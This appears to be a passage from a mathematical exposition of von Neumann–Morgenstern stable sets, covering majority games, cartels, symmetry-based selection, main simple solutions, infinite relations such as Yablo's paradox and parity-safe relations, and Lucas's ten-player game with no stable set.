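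- If player 3 gets less than c in y, then one of the other players, say player 1, gets at most ½. Since 1 − c is greater than ½, the member (1 − c, 0, c) gives more to both player 1 and player 3 and dominates y through them.

The argument fails when c is ½ or more. Players 1 and 2 then get at most ½ each in every member of D₃(c), so no member dominates (½, ½, 0). Adding that imputation at c = ½ does not repair the set, because it dominates every member of D₃(½) except (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). Removing the dominated members leaves the symmetric solution.

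The game is symmetric, so one can also fix the share of player 1 or player 2, which gives the sets D₁(c) and D₂(c). The discriminatory sets and the symmetric solution are the only stable sets. If every member of a stable set gives one particular player the same share c, the set must contain every imputation that gives that player c, because such imputations do not dominate one another. The set is then discriminatory, and c must be below ½.

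Aumann draws the imputations as a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two imputations that agree on one player's share lie on a line parallel to a side, and any two members of a stable set must agree in this way. If the members do not all lie on one such line, they must be the three corners of a smaller triangle with sides parallel to those of the large one, since no fourth point shares such a line with each of the three corners. If the small triangle points the same way as the large one, its corners do not dominate its centre. If it points the opposite way, each corner must touch a side of the large triangle, or some imputation on that side will be undominated. The only small triangle that does this has its corners at the midpoints of the sides, which are the three imputations of the symmetric solution.

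Every imputation therefore belongs to some stable set. The three shares add up to 1, so at least one player gets less than ½, and fixing that player's share gives a discriminatory set that contains the imputation. Even (1, 0, 0), which gives player 1 everything, belongs to D₂(0) and D₃(0). The equal division (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) belongs to three stable sets, one for each player. Knowing only that the outcome lies in some stable set does not rule out any division of the payoff.

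Each stable set on its own is nevertheless very restrictive, since it contains either three points of the triangle or one line segment across it. If a society keeps the same standard of behaviour while it plays the game repeatedly, two observed divisions could refute the theory, though one could not. For example, no stable set contains both (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.4), because the second dominates the first. The divisions (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) do not dominate each other, but no stable set contains both, because the only share on which they agree is above ½.

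### Cartels and arbitrary shapes

There can also be several stable sets when the core is not empty. In another of Aumann's examples, player 1 is a buyer and players 2 and 3 are sellers. The buyer and either seller can secure 1, as can all three together, but the two sellers alone can secure nothing. The core contains only (1, 0, 0), where the buyer gets the whole gain because the sellers compete with each other. Every stable set contains this imputation.

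The imputation (1, 0, 0) does not form a stable set alone, because it gives neither seller anything and so dominates nothing. One stable set contains all the imputations (1 − 2t, t, t), with t between 0 and ½. No member dominates another, because moving between them either helps the buyer and hurts both sellers or does the reverse. Any imputation outside the set gives one seller less than the other. Some member of the set dominates it by giving both the buyer and the worse-paid seller slightly more, at the better-paid seller's expense.

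Aumann interprets this set as a cartel in which the sellers bargain as one and split their takings equally. Other rules for splitting the takings also give stable sets, as long as neither seller's share falls when the total rises. Every imputation belongs to such a set for some fixed ratio between the sellers' shares. Together, the stable sets therefore again cover every imputation, although the core contains only one.

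With more players, the shape of a stable set can be almost arbitrary. In *A Solution Containing an Arbitrary Closed Component*, Shapley (1956) constructed a stable set around an arbitrary closed set (one that contains all its boundary points) and concluded that there is practically no limit to how complicated stable sets can be. The memorandum version, *N-Person Games — V*, uses an n-player simple game, in which every coalition either wins or loses. Any closed subset of a certain (n − 3)-dimensional convex region of the game's imputations can be part of a stable set. The rest of the stable set lies at a distance from that subset.

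With four players, the region is one-dimensional, so the chosen part might be a single point, a hundred scattered points or an interval. With five players, the region is two-dimensional, and the chosen part could have any outline one can draw. These details come from the choice of the closed set, so they cannot all reflect something important about the bargaining situation. Such stable sets are harder to defend than the discriminatory solutions or the cartels, which at least have a recognisable social interpretation.

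### Many social orders or a weak prediction?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not regard multiple solutions as a failure. They insisted that a solution must always exist, but thought the circularity of the definition made multiple solutions likely. They interpreted a solution as a standard of behaviour, so the same physical circumstances could support different, even contradictory, established orders of society. The complete answer to a problem was therefore the set of all its solutions, which is a set of sets of imputations. They acknowledged that this might seem unnaturally complicated, but considered that much complication desirable in a theory of society.

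Von Neumann and Morgenstern also hoped that the mathematics would contribute to an old controversy about whether several stable social orders could exist on the same physical basis. Real societies were too complex for the usual methods to settle the matter. Games of three or four players with several solutions would provide definite examples. These examples show that the idea is coherent, but not that actual societies have several stable orders, since that depends on whether the stability conditions describe those societies.

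Aumann describes how players behave under the two kinds of solution in the majority game. Under the symmetric solution, each partner can hold out for ½ by threatening to join the third player. Under a discriminatory solution, two players agree to exclude the third from the bargaining, give that player a fixed amount, and bargain over the rest. Suppose the standard is D₃(0) and player 1 is getting only 0.1 in the division (0.1, 0.9, 0). Player 1 could propose (½, 0, ½) to player 3, and both would gain. But that proposal is discredited because (0.6, 0.4, 0) conforms to the standard and gives players 1 and 2 more than the proposal would. All three players have the same opportunities, so player 3's exclusion comes from the standard and not from the payoffs.

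In *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, John Nash and Lloyd Shapley called the theory "unfortunately weak in its ability to predict the actions of the players" and also weak in its ability to assign a value to the game. They thought poker called for a different concept because its customary ethics rule out side payments and agreements before play. They looked for equilibrium points, in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

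For comparison, they also worked out what each coalition could secure in their poker game when the ante equals the bet. Whatever one player wins the others lose, so once we subtract what each player could secure alone, the game is a scaled version of the three-person majority game. The equilibrium gives player 3 about 85 per cent of the remaining payoff. This division lies in exactly two von Neumann–Morgenstern solutions, both discriminatory, one of which fixes player 1's share and the other player 2's. The theory is therefore compatible with the equilibrium, but also with every other division.

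Equilibrium points are not always unique either. Nash and Shapley's alternative gives a single prediction when the ante is no larger than the bet, but when the ante is about 1.04 times the bet, they found a family of equilibria along which player 3 gains at player 1's expense. Their alternative is also for a different problem, since it leaves out the binding agreements and side payments for which von Neumann and Morgenstern designed their solution.

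R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa also objected, in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*, that a theory with so many solutions predicts little. They are right if one knows only the rules of the game, but, as the defence holds, a stable set can still give sharp predictions if one also knows the prevailing standard. The theory does not explain how a society arrives at one standard rather than another, so one has to learn which standard prevails from elsewhere, such as history or observation.

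Nisan (2021), in *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, interprets a stable set as the set of outcomes that all players consider plausible. An outcome is implausible if a plausible outcome dominates it, because a coalition would then move to the plausible one. Players may rule out an outcome only if some plausible outcome dominates it. These two requirements are internal and external stability respectively, so several stable sets correspond to several consistent shared beliefs about which outcomes are plausible. Nisan also studies a generalisation in which players can hold different beliefs. It produces a great many solutions, which Nisan finds unsurprising because it assumes little about the players beyond basic rationality. On this view, one would reduce the number of solutions by learning more about the players, not by adding a condition to the definition.

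### Can symmetry select a stable set?

One way to choose among stable sets is to require equal treatment of players in equal positions. Talamàs (2017), in *Fair Stable Sets of Simple Games*, calls a stable set fair if every exchange of players that leaves the game unchanged also leaves the stable set unchanged. In the three-person majority game, the symmetric solution is the only fair stable set. The discriminatory sets are not fair because exchanging players 1 and 3 leaves the game unchanged but turns D₃(c) into D₁(c). In the market with one buyer and two sellers, the fair stable set is the one in which the cartel splits its takings equally.

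But fairness can select no stable set or more than one. It selects none in the four-cycle, because a renaming that preserves the relation exchanges the two stable sets. In the star, every renaming that preserves the relation keeps the centre in place and only rearranges the outer alternatives, so both stable sets are symmetric and fairness selects both.

Both problems also occur in games. Talamàs reports that in 1985 Mohamed Rabie found a simple game with no fair stable set, and Lucas (1968), in *On Solutions for n-Person Games*, had already described an eight-player game with no symmetric solution. Talamàs also gives a game with more than one fair stable set. Its players are a, b, c and d, and a coalition wins if it contains {a, b}, {b, c} or {c, d}. The game stays the same if a swaps with d and b swaps with c. One fair stable set contains all divisions of the payoff between b and c. Another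 contains every division that gives ½ to c and the rest to a and b, and every division that gives ½ to b and the rest to c and d. Players a and d get nothing in the first set, but each can get up to ½ in the second. The example is unusual because {a, b} and {c, d} both win even though they do not overlap.

Shapley asked in 1978 which simple games have a fair stable set, and in 2017 Talamàs described the question as still open. Talamàs showed how to combine fair stable sets of smaller games into one for a larger game, such as a legislature in which a bill must pass two chambers. This extends the range of games in which symmetry can help, but it does not make the resulting set unique.

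Even a unique symmetric solution can allow a wide range of outcomes. Aumann describes a game with ten players in which any eight can take the whole payoff. Raoul Bott proved that it has only one symmetric solution, in which one player gets nothing and the other nine form three groups of three, with equal shares inside each group. Three players are just enough to block a decision, because the remaining seven cannot win. The solution does not determine how much each group gets or who belongs to it. One group might take everything, with ⅓ for each member, or all nine players might get 1/9 each.

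A more basic objection to selecting by fairness is that it starts from principles about what ought to happen. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered such principles necessarily arbitrary and wanted instead to find where the equilibrium of forces lies. A discriminatory solution can be unfair and still satisfy both stability conditions. Its unfairness is a reason not to recommend it, but rejecting it as a prediction requires evidence that people follow fair standards.

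### Main simple solutions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern found another natural candidate for certain voting games, which they called the main simple solution. In a weighted majority game, each player has a weight, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. Call a winning coalition minimal if it would lose without any one of its members. The construction requires two conditions:

- Of any coalition and the coalition of all other players, exactly one wins. Such a game is called strong.
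- One can choose the weights so that every minimal winning coalition has exactly the quota. Such a game is called homogeneous.

When the weights are scaled so that the quota is 1, the main simple solution contains one imputation for each minimal winning coalition. In that imputation, each member of the coalition receives their weight and everyone else receives nothing.

For example, give four players the weights 2, 1, 1 and 1, with a quota of 3. Player 1 can win with any one of the others, or the other three can win together. Dividing the weights by 3 gives the main simple solution

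(⅔, ⅓, 0, 0), (⅔, 0, ⅓, 0), (⅔, 0, 0, ⅓), (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

Aumann's proof that such a set is stable uses both conditions. To prove internal stability, suppose one member of the set dominates another. The players who gain must all belong to the dominating imputation's minimal winning coalition, since nobody else receives anything. They must also form a winning coalition, so they include every member of that minimal coalition. But two winning coalitions in a strong game always have a player in common, and that player receives the same weight in both imputations and cannot gain.

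For external stability, take any imputation z and consider the players who get less than their weight in it. If they form a winning coalition, it contains a minimal winning coalition whose members would all gain by getting their weights, so an imputation in the set dominates z. Otherwise the remaining players form a winning coalition, because the game is strong. It contains a minimal winning coalition whose members all get at least their weights in z. By homogeneity, those weights add up to the whole payoff, so z must be in the set.

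Where it exists, the main simple solution predicts how every minimal winning coalition would divide the payoff, but not which coalition will form. In the three-person majority game, it is the symmetric solution.

The method applies only to some games. Aumann gives an example with weights 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 5. The three heavier players form a minimal winning coalition, and replacing any one of them with a lighter player gives another, so homogeneous weights would have to be equal for all six players. But two lighter players can also replace one heavier player in a coalition of two heavier players and one lighter one, so each weight would have to equal twice itself. All the weights would then be zero, and no coalition could reach a positive quota.

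The construction can also fail when the game is not strong. The market with one buyer and two sellers is not strong, since neither the buyer alone nor the two sellers together can win. Suitable weights still exist, with α for the buyer and 1 − α for each seller. If α is less than 1, the construction leaves out the core imputation (1, 0, 0), which every stable set must contain. If α is 1, it gives only that imputation, which dominates no others.

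Ray and Vohra (2015) point out in *Supplement to "The Farsighted Stable Set"* that a game with a main simple solution may have other stable sets. The discriminatory sets of the majority game are an example. They are also internally and externally stable, so preferring the main simple solution requires a further assumption, for instance that players' shares should depend only on their voting weights.

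## What goes wrong when there are infinitely many alternatives?

An acyclic relation on an infinite set may have no stable set, or more than one. If we keep moving from each alternative to one that dominates it, we can go on forever without returning to an earlier one.

### Two relations on the natural numbers

Let the alternatives be 0, 1, 2, … and let every larger number dominate every smaller one. This relation is transitive and has no cycle. Of any two numbers, one dominates the other, so an internally stable set has at most one member. But {n} does not dominate n + 1, and the empty set dominates nothing, so there is no stable set. *Kernels of digraphs with finitely many ends* (Walicki, 2019) treats this as the standard example of a relation with neither an odd cycle nor a stable set.

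Examining finite parts of the relation cannot reveal the failure, because the largest member of any non-empty finite set of numbers is a stable set by itself. Having infinitely many alternatives is not enough to cause the failure either, since {0} is stable if smaller numbers dominate larger ones instead.

Uniqueness fails in a second relation, in which n + 1 is the only number that dominates n. A number then belongs to a stable set exactly when its successor does not. Membership alternates, so there are exactly two stable sets, the even numbers and the odd numbers. A finite relation with two stable sets must contain an even cycle, but this relation has no cycles. *Sometime a Paradox, Now Proof* (2019) uses the same alternation to show that a relation made up of separate cycles and separate chains of this kind has a stable set exactly when no cycle has odd length.

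### Yablo's paradox

The first relation has the same structure as a well-known paradox about truth. Each alternative can be read as a sentence stating that all its dominators are false. An assignment of truth values is consistent if each sentence is true exactly when all its dominators are false. If V is the set of true sentences, this condition is V = X ∖ D(V), so the consistent assignments correspond exactly to the stable sets. An undominated alternative is a trivially true sentence, and a three-cycle is a circle of three sentences, each stating that the next is false.

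Yablo (1993), in *Paradox without Self-Reference*, considers an infinite sequence of sentences, each stating that every later sentence is untrue. Suppose one of them is true. Then all later sentences are untrue, including the next one. But the next one states only that the sentences after it are untrue, and they are, so it is also true, which is a contradiction. Hence no sentence in the sequence can be true. But if all of them are untrue, then each correctly states that the later ones are untrue, so all of them are true. If the sentences are numbered, the first half of the argument shows that no number can belong to a stable set, and the second half shows that the empty set is not stable.

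Yablo wanted to show that a paradox like the liar ("this sentence is false") does not require self-reference. Graham Priest objected in 1997 that the sentences all come from a single predicate that refers to itself, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox*. That dispute is about how to express the sentences in a formal language. Whoever is right, the dominance relation between the numbers has no cycle.

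The encyclopedia also reports Jeffrey Ketland's result, which shows how much the paradox depends on the whole infinite sequence. We cannot derive a contradiction in first-order arithmetic from the sentences taken one by one, because the axioms allow models with additional numbers above all the ordinary ones. A true sentence at one of these additional numbers can make all the ordinary sentences false. Similarly, if we add to the natural numbers one alternative that dominates them all, that alternative is a stable set by itself.

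### Richardson's theorem for infinite sets

Richardson's theorem has an infinite form, which Walicki states as follows. A relation without odd cycles has a stable set if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- Each alternative has only finitely many dominators.
- There is no infinite ascending chain, meaning an infinite sequence of distinct alternatives in which each dominates the one before it.

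A finite relation meets both conditions automatically. The natural numbers with every larger number dominating every smaller one meet neither.

The first condition works because whether an alternative belongs to the set then depends on only finitely many others. Stability requires that an alternative be in the set exactly when none of its dominators is. Any finite group of alternatives, together with their dominators, is still finite and has no odd cycle, so it has a stable set, which meets this requirement for every alternative in the original group. By the compactness theorem of logic, all the requirements can hold together if every finite selection of them can. In Yablo's relation, the requirement for 0 involves infinitely many other numbers, so the theorem does not apply.

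If the relation is acyclic, the procedure for finite relations still works under the second condition. Every search for an undominated alternative ends, so there is always an alternative to accept, although the procedure may need infinitely many rounds. As in the finite case, it produces the only stable set.

Neither condition is necessary for a stable set to exist. In one of Walicki's examples, infinitely many extra alternatives sit between each number n and n + 1. They all dominate n, and n + 1 dominates all of them. Every number therefore has infinitely many dominators, and there are infinite ascending chains. Yet the numbers form one stable set, and the extra alternatives form another.

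Excluding Yablo's relation is also not enough, because other relations can impose the same condition. For each i, take three alternatives aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ. Let cᵢ dominate bᵢ, let aᵢ₊₁ dominate cᵢ, and let bᵢ and all later b's dominate aᵢ. Then bᵢ is in a stable set exactly when cᵢ is out, which is exactly when aᵢ₊₁ is in. So aᵢ is in exactly when all later a's are out, which is Yablo's condition. But Walicki points out that this relation contains no copy of Yablo's, even if longer chains can replace single steps of dominance.

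### Parity-safe relations

In both examples, many separate routes lead up to the same ascending chain. A route from x is a finite sequence of distinct alternatives, starting at x, in which each alternative after x dominates the one before it. An infinite fan from x to an ascending chain is an infinite collection of routes from x to members of the chain that share only x. Walicki calls a relation safe if it has no odd cycle and no ascending chain in which infinitely many members have an infinite fan to the chain. Walicki conjectured that every safe relation has a stable set.

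But safety also excludes some relations that have stable sets. Take the natural numbers again, but let a larger number dominate a smaller one only if their difference is odd. *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* calls this the "odd Yablo" relation. Every number still has an infinite fan to the chain 0, 1, 2, …, so the relation is not safe. But no even number dominates another, and every odd number n is dominated by the even number n + 1, so the even numbers form a stable set. The odd numbers form the only other one. Richardson's 1946 theorem already covers this case, since its proof extends to infinite relations whose alternatives can be split into two sets with no dominance inside either set.

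The relations differ in whether the same two numbers can be linked by both an odd and an even number of steps. In Yablo's relation they can, since 2 dominates 0 directly and also dominates 1, which dominates 0. If 2 is in the set, it excludes 0 directly, but it also excludes 1, which removes an obstacle to including 0. In the odd version, the routes between any two numbers are either all odd or all even in length, so this conflict doesn't arise.

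In November 2026 Sjur Dyrkolbotn, Claude Fable 5.2 (a language model made by Anthropic) and Michał Walicki turned this observation into a theorem. They number the members of an ascending chain 0, 1, 2, and so on. A route that ends at member n has even type if n plus its number of steps is even, and odd type otherwise. An infinite fan is mixed if it contains infinitely many routes of each type. A relation is parity-safe if it has no odd cycle and no ascending chain in which infinitely many members have a mixed fan to the chain.

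In Yablo's relation, the one-step route from 0 to n has the parity of n + 1, so the fan is mixed, with both even and odd routes. In the odd version, the one-step routes from 0 lead only to odd n, so n + 1 is always even.

The theorem also limits the number of ends. An end is roughly a direction in which ascending chains can go. Two chains belong to the same end if routes remain from each to the other after deleting any finite set of alternatives. Yablo's relation has one end, and countably many unconnected copies of it have countably many ends. A tree in which every alternative has two dominators of its own has uncountably many ends, one for each infinite sequence of left and right turns.

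By the theorem, every parity-safe relation with at most countably many ends has a stable set, and so does every subset of its alternatives, however many alternatives there are. Since safe relations are parity-safe, this proves the earlier conjecture for relations with at most countably many ends. Walicki's 2019 paper had proved the conjecture for finitely many ends, but it used a coarser definition of an end that can count uncountably many of the new ends as one, so neither result simply contains the other.

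The proof begins with regions, which are sets of alternatives that have only finitely many dominators outside the set. A region is sound if it and all its subsets have stable sets. If there are no odd cycles and every alternative lies in a sound region, one can combine stable sets of the regions into a stable set for the whole relation. This result covers the first of Richardson's two conditions, because an alternative with finitely many dominators is a sound region by itself.

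Combining the regions takes care, because each may have several stable sets and the choices must agree. Suppose there are two separate ascending chains, a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, and that b₀ also dominates an alternative s while a₀ also dominates an alternative t. One region consists of s and the a's, the other of t and the b's. Each chain has two stable sets, so the first region could follow the rule that a₀ is in the stable set exactly when b₀ is out, and the second the rule that b₀ is in exactly when a₀ is in. These rules contradict each other. The proof avoids this by letting an alternative's membership depend only on outside alternatives to which it has a route. There is no route between a₀ and b₀ in either direction, so neither rule is allowed. Cycles of even length need a further restriction.

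Suppose a parity-safe relation, or some subset of its alternatives, has no stable set. Then some alternatives lie in no sound region, and an ascending chain runs through infinitely many of them. By parity-safety, at least one of these alternatives has no mixed fan to the chain. Call it q. We can therefore delete finitely many alternatives so that all remaining routes from q to the far part of the chain have the same type. The alternatives on those routes split into two sides, as in odd Yablo, so they cannot cause the failure. The cause must lie among the alternatives that q can still reach but that have no remaining route to the chain. These contain another ascending chain of the same kind, which belongs to a different end.

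By repeating this step for each entry in any list of ends, one can build an ascending chain whose end is not on the list. A parity-safe relation that violates the theorem's conclusion must therefore have uncountably many ends. Whether such a relation exists is open. The tree is not an example, because each of its alternatives has only two dominators. The theorem has a computer-checked proof in the proof language Lean. According to *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect*, the results came from several hours of guided interaction with Claude, which also did most of the formalisation.

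### Compactness and continuity

Richardson's conditions are of little use for the imputations of a game, such as the one that William Lucas showed has no stable set. If x dominates y through some coalition, every imputation on the straight line between them also dominates y, and those closer to x dominate those closer to y. So y has infinitely many dominators and there is an infinite ascending chain, which means both conditions fail whenever one imputation dominates another.

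Topological conditions instead use the closeness of alternatives. On the interval from 0 to 1, let larger numbers dominate smaller ones. Then {1} is the only stable set. If we remove the point 1, no stable set exists, just as with the natural numbers, and the interval is no longer compact. A set is compact if, whenever a family of open sets covers it, finitely many of those open sets also cover it.

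Salonen and Vartiainen (2004), in *On the Existence of Undominated Elements of Acyclic Relations*, quote a theorem of José Alcantud's: an acyclic relation has an undominated alternative if and only if X has a compact topology in which the set of alternatives that x dominates is open for every x. The "if" direction has a short proof. If every alternative had a dominator, these open sets would cover X, so by compactness finitely many alternatives would together dominate everything. Each of them would have a dominator among the others, and following these dominators would produce a cycle, contradicting acyclicity.

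Dominance between imputations meets the topological requirements, because a small enough change in y does not affect a coalition's strict preference for x over y. Games can still have empty cores, because dominance can have cycles. The theorem also guarantees only a nonempty core, not a stable set. If we add to the natural numbers of the first example an alternative that neither dominates nor is dominated by any of them, the core is no longer empty, but there is still no stable set.

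Salonen and Vartiainen study closed dominance relations, meaning that if xₙ dominates yₙ for every n and the sequences converge to x and y, then x dominates y. They show that a closed relation without cycles on a compact set can still have an empty core. On a circle of radius 1, let each point be dominated only by the point one unit clockwise along the circle. There is no cycle, because the circumference is 2π and no whole number of unit steps leads back to the start. But every point is dominated, so the core is empty.

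This relation has stable sets, by Richardson's theorem, since each point has only one dominator, but none of them has a well-defined length. A rotation by one unit exchanges a stable set with its complement, so a stable set with a well-defined length would take up half the circle. A rotation by two units leaves the stable set unchanged, but a set with a well-defined length can be unchanged under that rotation only if it takes up essentially none or all of the circle. Without a well-defined length, a stable set would be hard to use as a prediction or a recommendation.

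Salonen and Vartiainen also require every non-empty closed subset of X to have a member that nothing in that subset dominates. One can then remove the undominated alternatives layer by layer, and by compactness this ends after finitely many layers. No ascending chain can have more members than there are layers, so the relation meets the second of Richardson's conditions and has exactly one stable set.

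That stable set can be larger than the core. In an example from the journal version, *On the existence of undominated elements of acyclic relations* (2010), X is the interval from 0 to 3, and each number x dominates x − 1 and x − 2 when these are in the interval. The core consists of the numbers above 2, which dominate everything else except 0. Only 1 and 2 dominate 0, and 3 dominates both of them, so the stable set consists of 0 and the numbers above 2.

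In *Characterizing von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Infinite Sets* (July 2026), Andrikopoulos and Sampanis ask when the core is stable. They use the one-way convention, so their core is the set of maximal elements, those that nothing dominates one way. Their theorem is that, under certain assumptions, this set is non-empty and stable exactly when X has a compact topology in which the set of alternatives that x dominates is open for every x, and the order generated by chains of dominance is closed.

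One of the theorem's assumptions is that there are no strict cycles, which excludes the four-cycle and the three-person majority game. The theorem also does not cover stable sets larger than the set of maximal elements, such as the one in the interval example.

Another assumption causes a more serious difficulty. Andrikopoulos and Sampanis require, roughly, that if x dominates z, then x also dominates every y that fits some partial description of z. Their definition allows a partial description to contain no information, and every alternative fits such a description. If x dominates anything, it would then have to dominate everything, including itself, so the assumption rules out all one-way dominance.

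Dropping the assumption makes the theorem false. Suppose a R b and b R c, with no other dominance. If every set is open, the topology is compact and has both properties, but the core {a} does not dominate c. A useful version would need a weaker assumption that still excludes this chain.

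## Do cooperative games and matching markets have stable sets?

Some cooperative games have no stable set. The first example with side payments appeared in 1967, twenty-three years after stable sets were defined. In matching, whether a stable set exists depends on who can match with whom. A market that pairs each firm with at most one worker has exactly one stable set. A market in which firms hire teams almost always has at least one, but a group of people choosing roommates may have none.

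### The search for a counterexample

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that there could be "no concessions as regards existence". They thought the theory would need a fundamental change if even one game had no solution. In the same passage, which Ray and Vohra quote, they admitted that they had no general proof but had found solutions in every case they had considered.

If players cannot pay one another, games with no stable set are easy to construct, and Richard Stearns published one in 1964. Such games are harder to find when side payments are allowed, because a coalition can then divide its payoff in infinitely many ways, and some set of divisions may be stable even if no fixed division is.

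Lucas reached a counterexample through games with unusual stable sets. *A Counterexample in Game Theory* (1967) describes a five-player game whose only stable set is strictly larger than its core, refuting two conjectures Shapley stated in 1953. *Games with Unique Solutions That Are Nonconvex* (1969), which Lucas submitted in June 1967, contains an eight-player game that uses most of the later construction.

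The game's eight players form four pairs, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, and each pair can secure 1. The coalition {1, 4, 6, 7}, with one player from each pair, can secure 2. All the players together get 4, and every other coalition gets 0. Let H be the set of imputations that give each pair exactly 1. The core consists of the members of H that give players 1, 4, 6 and 7 a total of at least 2.

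The core dominates everything outside H. For every t between 0 and 1, it contains the imputation

(t, 1 − t, t, 1 − t, t, 1 − t, t, 1 − t),

because players 1 and 7 get t each and players 4 and 6 get 1 − t each, which adds up to 2. An imputation outside H gives some pair less than 1, and a suitable t then gives both members of that pair more. Any stable set must therefore lie inside H.

Pairs have no further effect inside H because each pair's total is the same throughout H, so only {1, 4, 6, 7} matters. If each of these four players gets less than 1 and their total is less than 2, some core imputation gives all four more, for a total of 2. If one of them gets 1, that player cannot gain within H. The only stable set therefore consists of the core and all members of H in which player 1, 4, 6 or 7 gets exactly 1.

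This set is not convex, so an average of its members need not belong to it. For example, the stable set includes three members of H that each give 1 to player 8, 1 to a different player among 1, 4 and 6, and 0 to the other two. Their average gives players 1, 4 and 6 a third each and player 7 nothing, so the core dominates it and it lies outside the set. A five-player game in Lucas's 1968 study also has a unique, non-convex stable set.

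### Lucas's ten-player game

Lucas described a game with no stable set in November 1967 and published it in *A game with no solution* (1968). A memorandum, *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution* (1968), gave the detailed argument, and the journal version followed in 1969. The game has ten players and this characteristic function:

| Coalitions | Value of each |
|---|---|
| All ten players | 5 |
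| {1, 3, 5, 7, 9} | 4 |
| {1, 3, 7, 9}, {1, 5, 7, 9}, {3, 5, 7, 9} | 3 |
| {1, 3, 7}, {1, 5, 7}, {3, 5, 7}, {1, 3, 9}, {1, 5, 9}, {3, 5, 9} | 2 |
| {1, 4, 7, 9}, {3, 6, 7, 9}, {2, 5, 7, 9} | 2 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8}, {9, 10} | 1 |
| Every other coalition | 0 |

Let B be the set of imputations that give each of the five pairs a total of exactly 1. In B, no player gets more than 1, and each even-numbered player gets 1 minus the odd-numbered partner's share. The core consists of the members of B in which the five odd-numbered players get at least 4 in total. It is nonempty because it contains the imputation that gives each odd-numbered player 1 and everyone else 0.

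The trouble comes from three regions of B:

- E₁, where players 3 and 5 get 1 each and player 1 gets less than 1;
- E₃, where players 5 and 1 get 1 each and player 3 gets less than 1;
- E₅, where players 1 and 3 get 1 each and player 5 gets less than 1.

In all three, players 7 and 9 get less than 1 in total. Members of E₃ can dominate members of E₁, members of E₅ can dominate members of E₃, and members of E₁ can dominate members of E₅. Each of the following imputations dominates the one above it:

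| Region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| E₃ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| E₅ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| E₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Players 1, 4, 7 and 9 make the first move, from E₁ to E₃. All four gain, and their new shares add up to 1.9, within the 2 they can secure together. Players 3, 6, 7 and 9 make the next move, and players 2, 5, 7 and 9 make the last. Players 7 and 9 gain from every move. Nisan compares this to a game of hot potato among players 1, 3 and 5, in which whoever has less than 1 can pass the loss on to another.

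Nisan's short account leaves out the even-numbered players, and so treats every member of E₃ as dominating the first imputation if it gives players 7 and 9 more. That is not quite enough. Suppose the second imputation gave player 3 only 0.3 and player 4 the other 0.7. Players 1, 4, 7 and 9 would then need 1 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.1, which is more than they can secure. For a member y of E₃ to dominate a member x of E₁, it must satisfy

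y₇ > x₇, y₉ > x₉ and y₇ + y₉ ≤ y₃.

The last inequality means that the four shares 1, 1 − y₃, y₇ and y₉ add up to at most 2. The corresponding conditions for the other two regions replace y₃ with the share of player 5 or player 1. Nisan's argument still works after the correction because this inequality involves only the dominating imputation.

### Why the game has no stable set

Suppose V is a stable set. It contains the core, so it must exclude everything that the core dominates.

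The core dominates every imputation outside B. An imputation outside B gives some pair less than 1 in total. For any division of 1 between the members of that pair, the core contains an imputation with that division in which the other four odd-numbered players get 1 each. One of these imputations makes both members of the pair better off.

The core also dominates many imputations in B. In the table, every coalition of only odd-numbered players has a value one less than its size. Let T be such a coalition, and suppose an imputation gives each member of T less than 1 and T as a whole less than it can secure. We can raise every member's share until T gets exactly what it can secure, and give 1 to each odd-numbered player outside T. The odd-numbered players then get 4 in total, so the new imputation is in the core, and it dominates the original through T.

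Now take any x in E₁ and ask which members of B dominate it. They cannot do so through a pair, whose total is the same in all of B, or through a coalition that contains player 3 or 5, who already get the maximum. That leaves only {1, 4, 7, 9}. If y dominates x through this coalition, player 4 must get more than 0, so y₃ < 1. Substituting 1 − y₃ for y₄ in the limit of 2 gives

y₁ + y₇ + y₉ ≤ 1 + y₃.

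There are three cases:

1. One of players 7 and 9 gets 1 in y. If it is player 7, then y₁ + y₉ ≤ y₃, so players 1, 3 and 9 get less than 1 each and less than 2 in total. The core dominates y through them. If it is player 9, the same argument works with players 1, 3 and 7.
2. Players 7 and 9 both get less than 1, and so does at least one of players 1 and 5. The odd-numbered players who get less than 1 are then {1, 3, 7, 9}, {3, 5, 7, 9} or all five. In each case the inequality puts their total below what they can secure, so the core dominates y.
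3. Players 7 and 9 both get less than 1, and players 1 and 5 get 1 each. Then y₇ + y₉ ≤ y₃ < 1, so y is in E₃. The core cannot use players 3, 7 and 9 to dominate y, because that coalition has value 0.

V excludes everything that the core dominates, so only members of V in E₃ can dominate members of E₁. Cyclically permuting players 1, 3 and 5, and their partners in the same way, leaves the game unchanged. By the same argument, only members of V in E₅ can dominate members of E₃, and only those in E₁ can dominate members of E₅.

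V must contain a point from these regions, because otherwise nothing in V would dominate their members. Suppose V contains a point x in E₁; the other cases are the same. Since x₇ + x₉ is less than 1, some y in E₃ gives players 7 and 9 more than x does and dominates x. Because V is internally stable, y is not in V. External stability then requires some z in V to dominate y, and z must be in E₅.

The same step applies to z. Some w in E₁ dominates z and therefore lies outside V, so V must contain some u in E₃ that dominates w. Players 7 and 9 have gained at every move, so u gives both of them more than x does. Also, u₇ + u₉ ≤ u₃, because otherwise u could not dominate w. So u dominates x, but both are in V, which contradicts internal stability.

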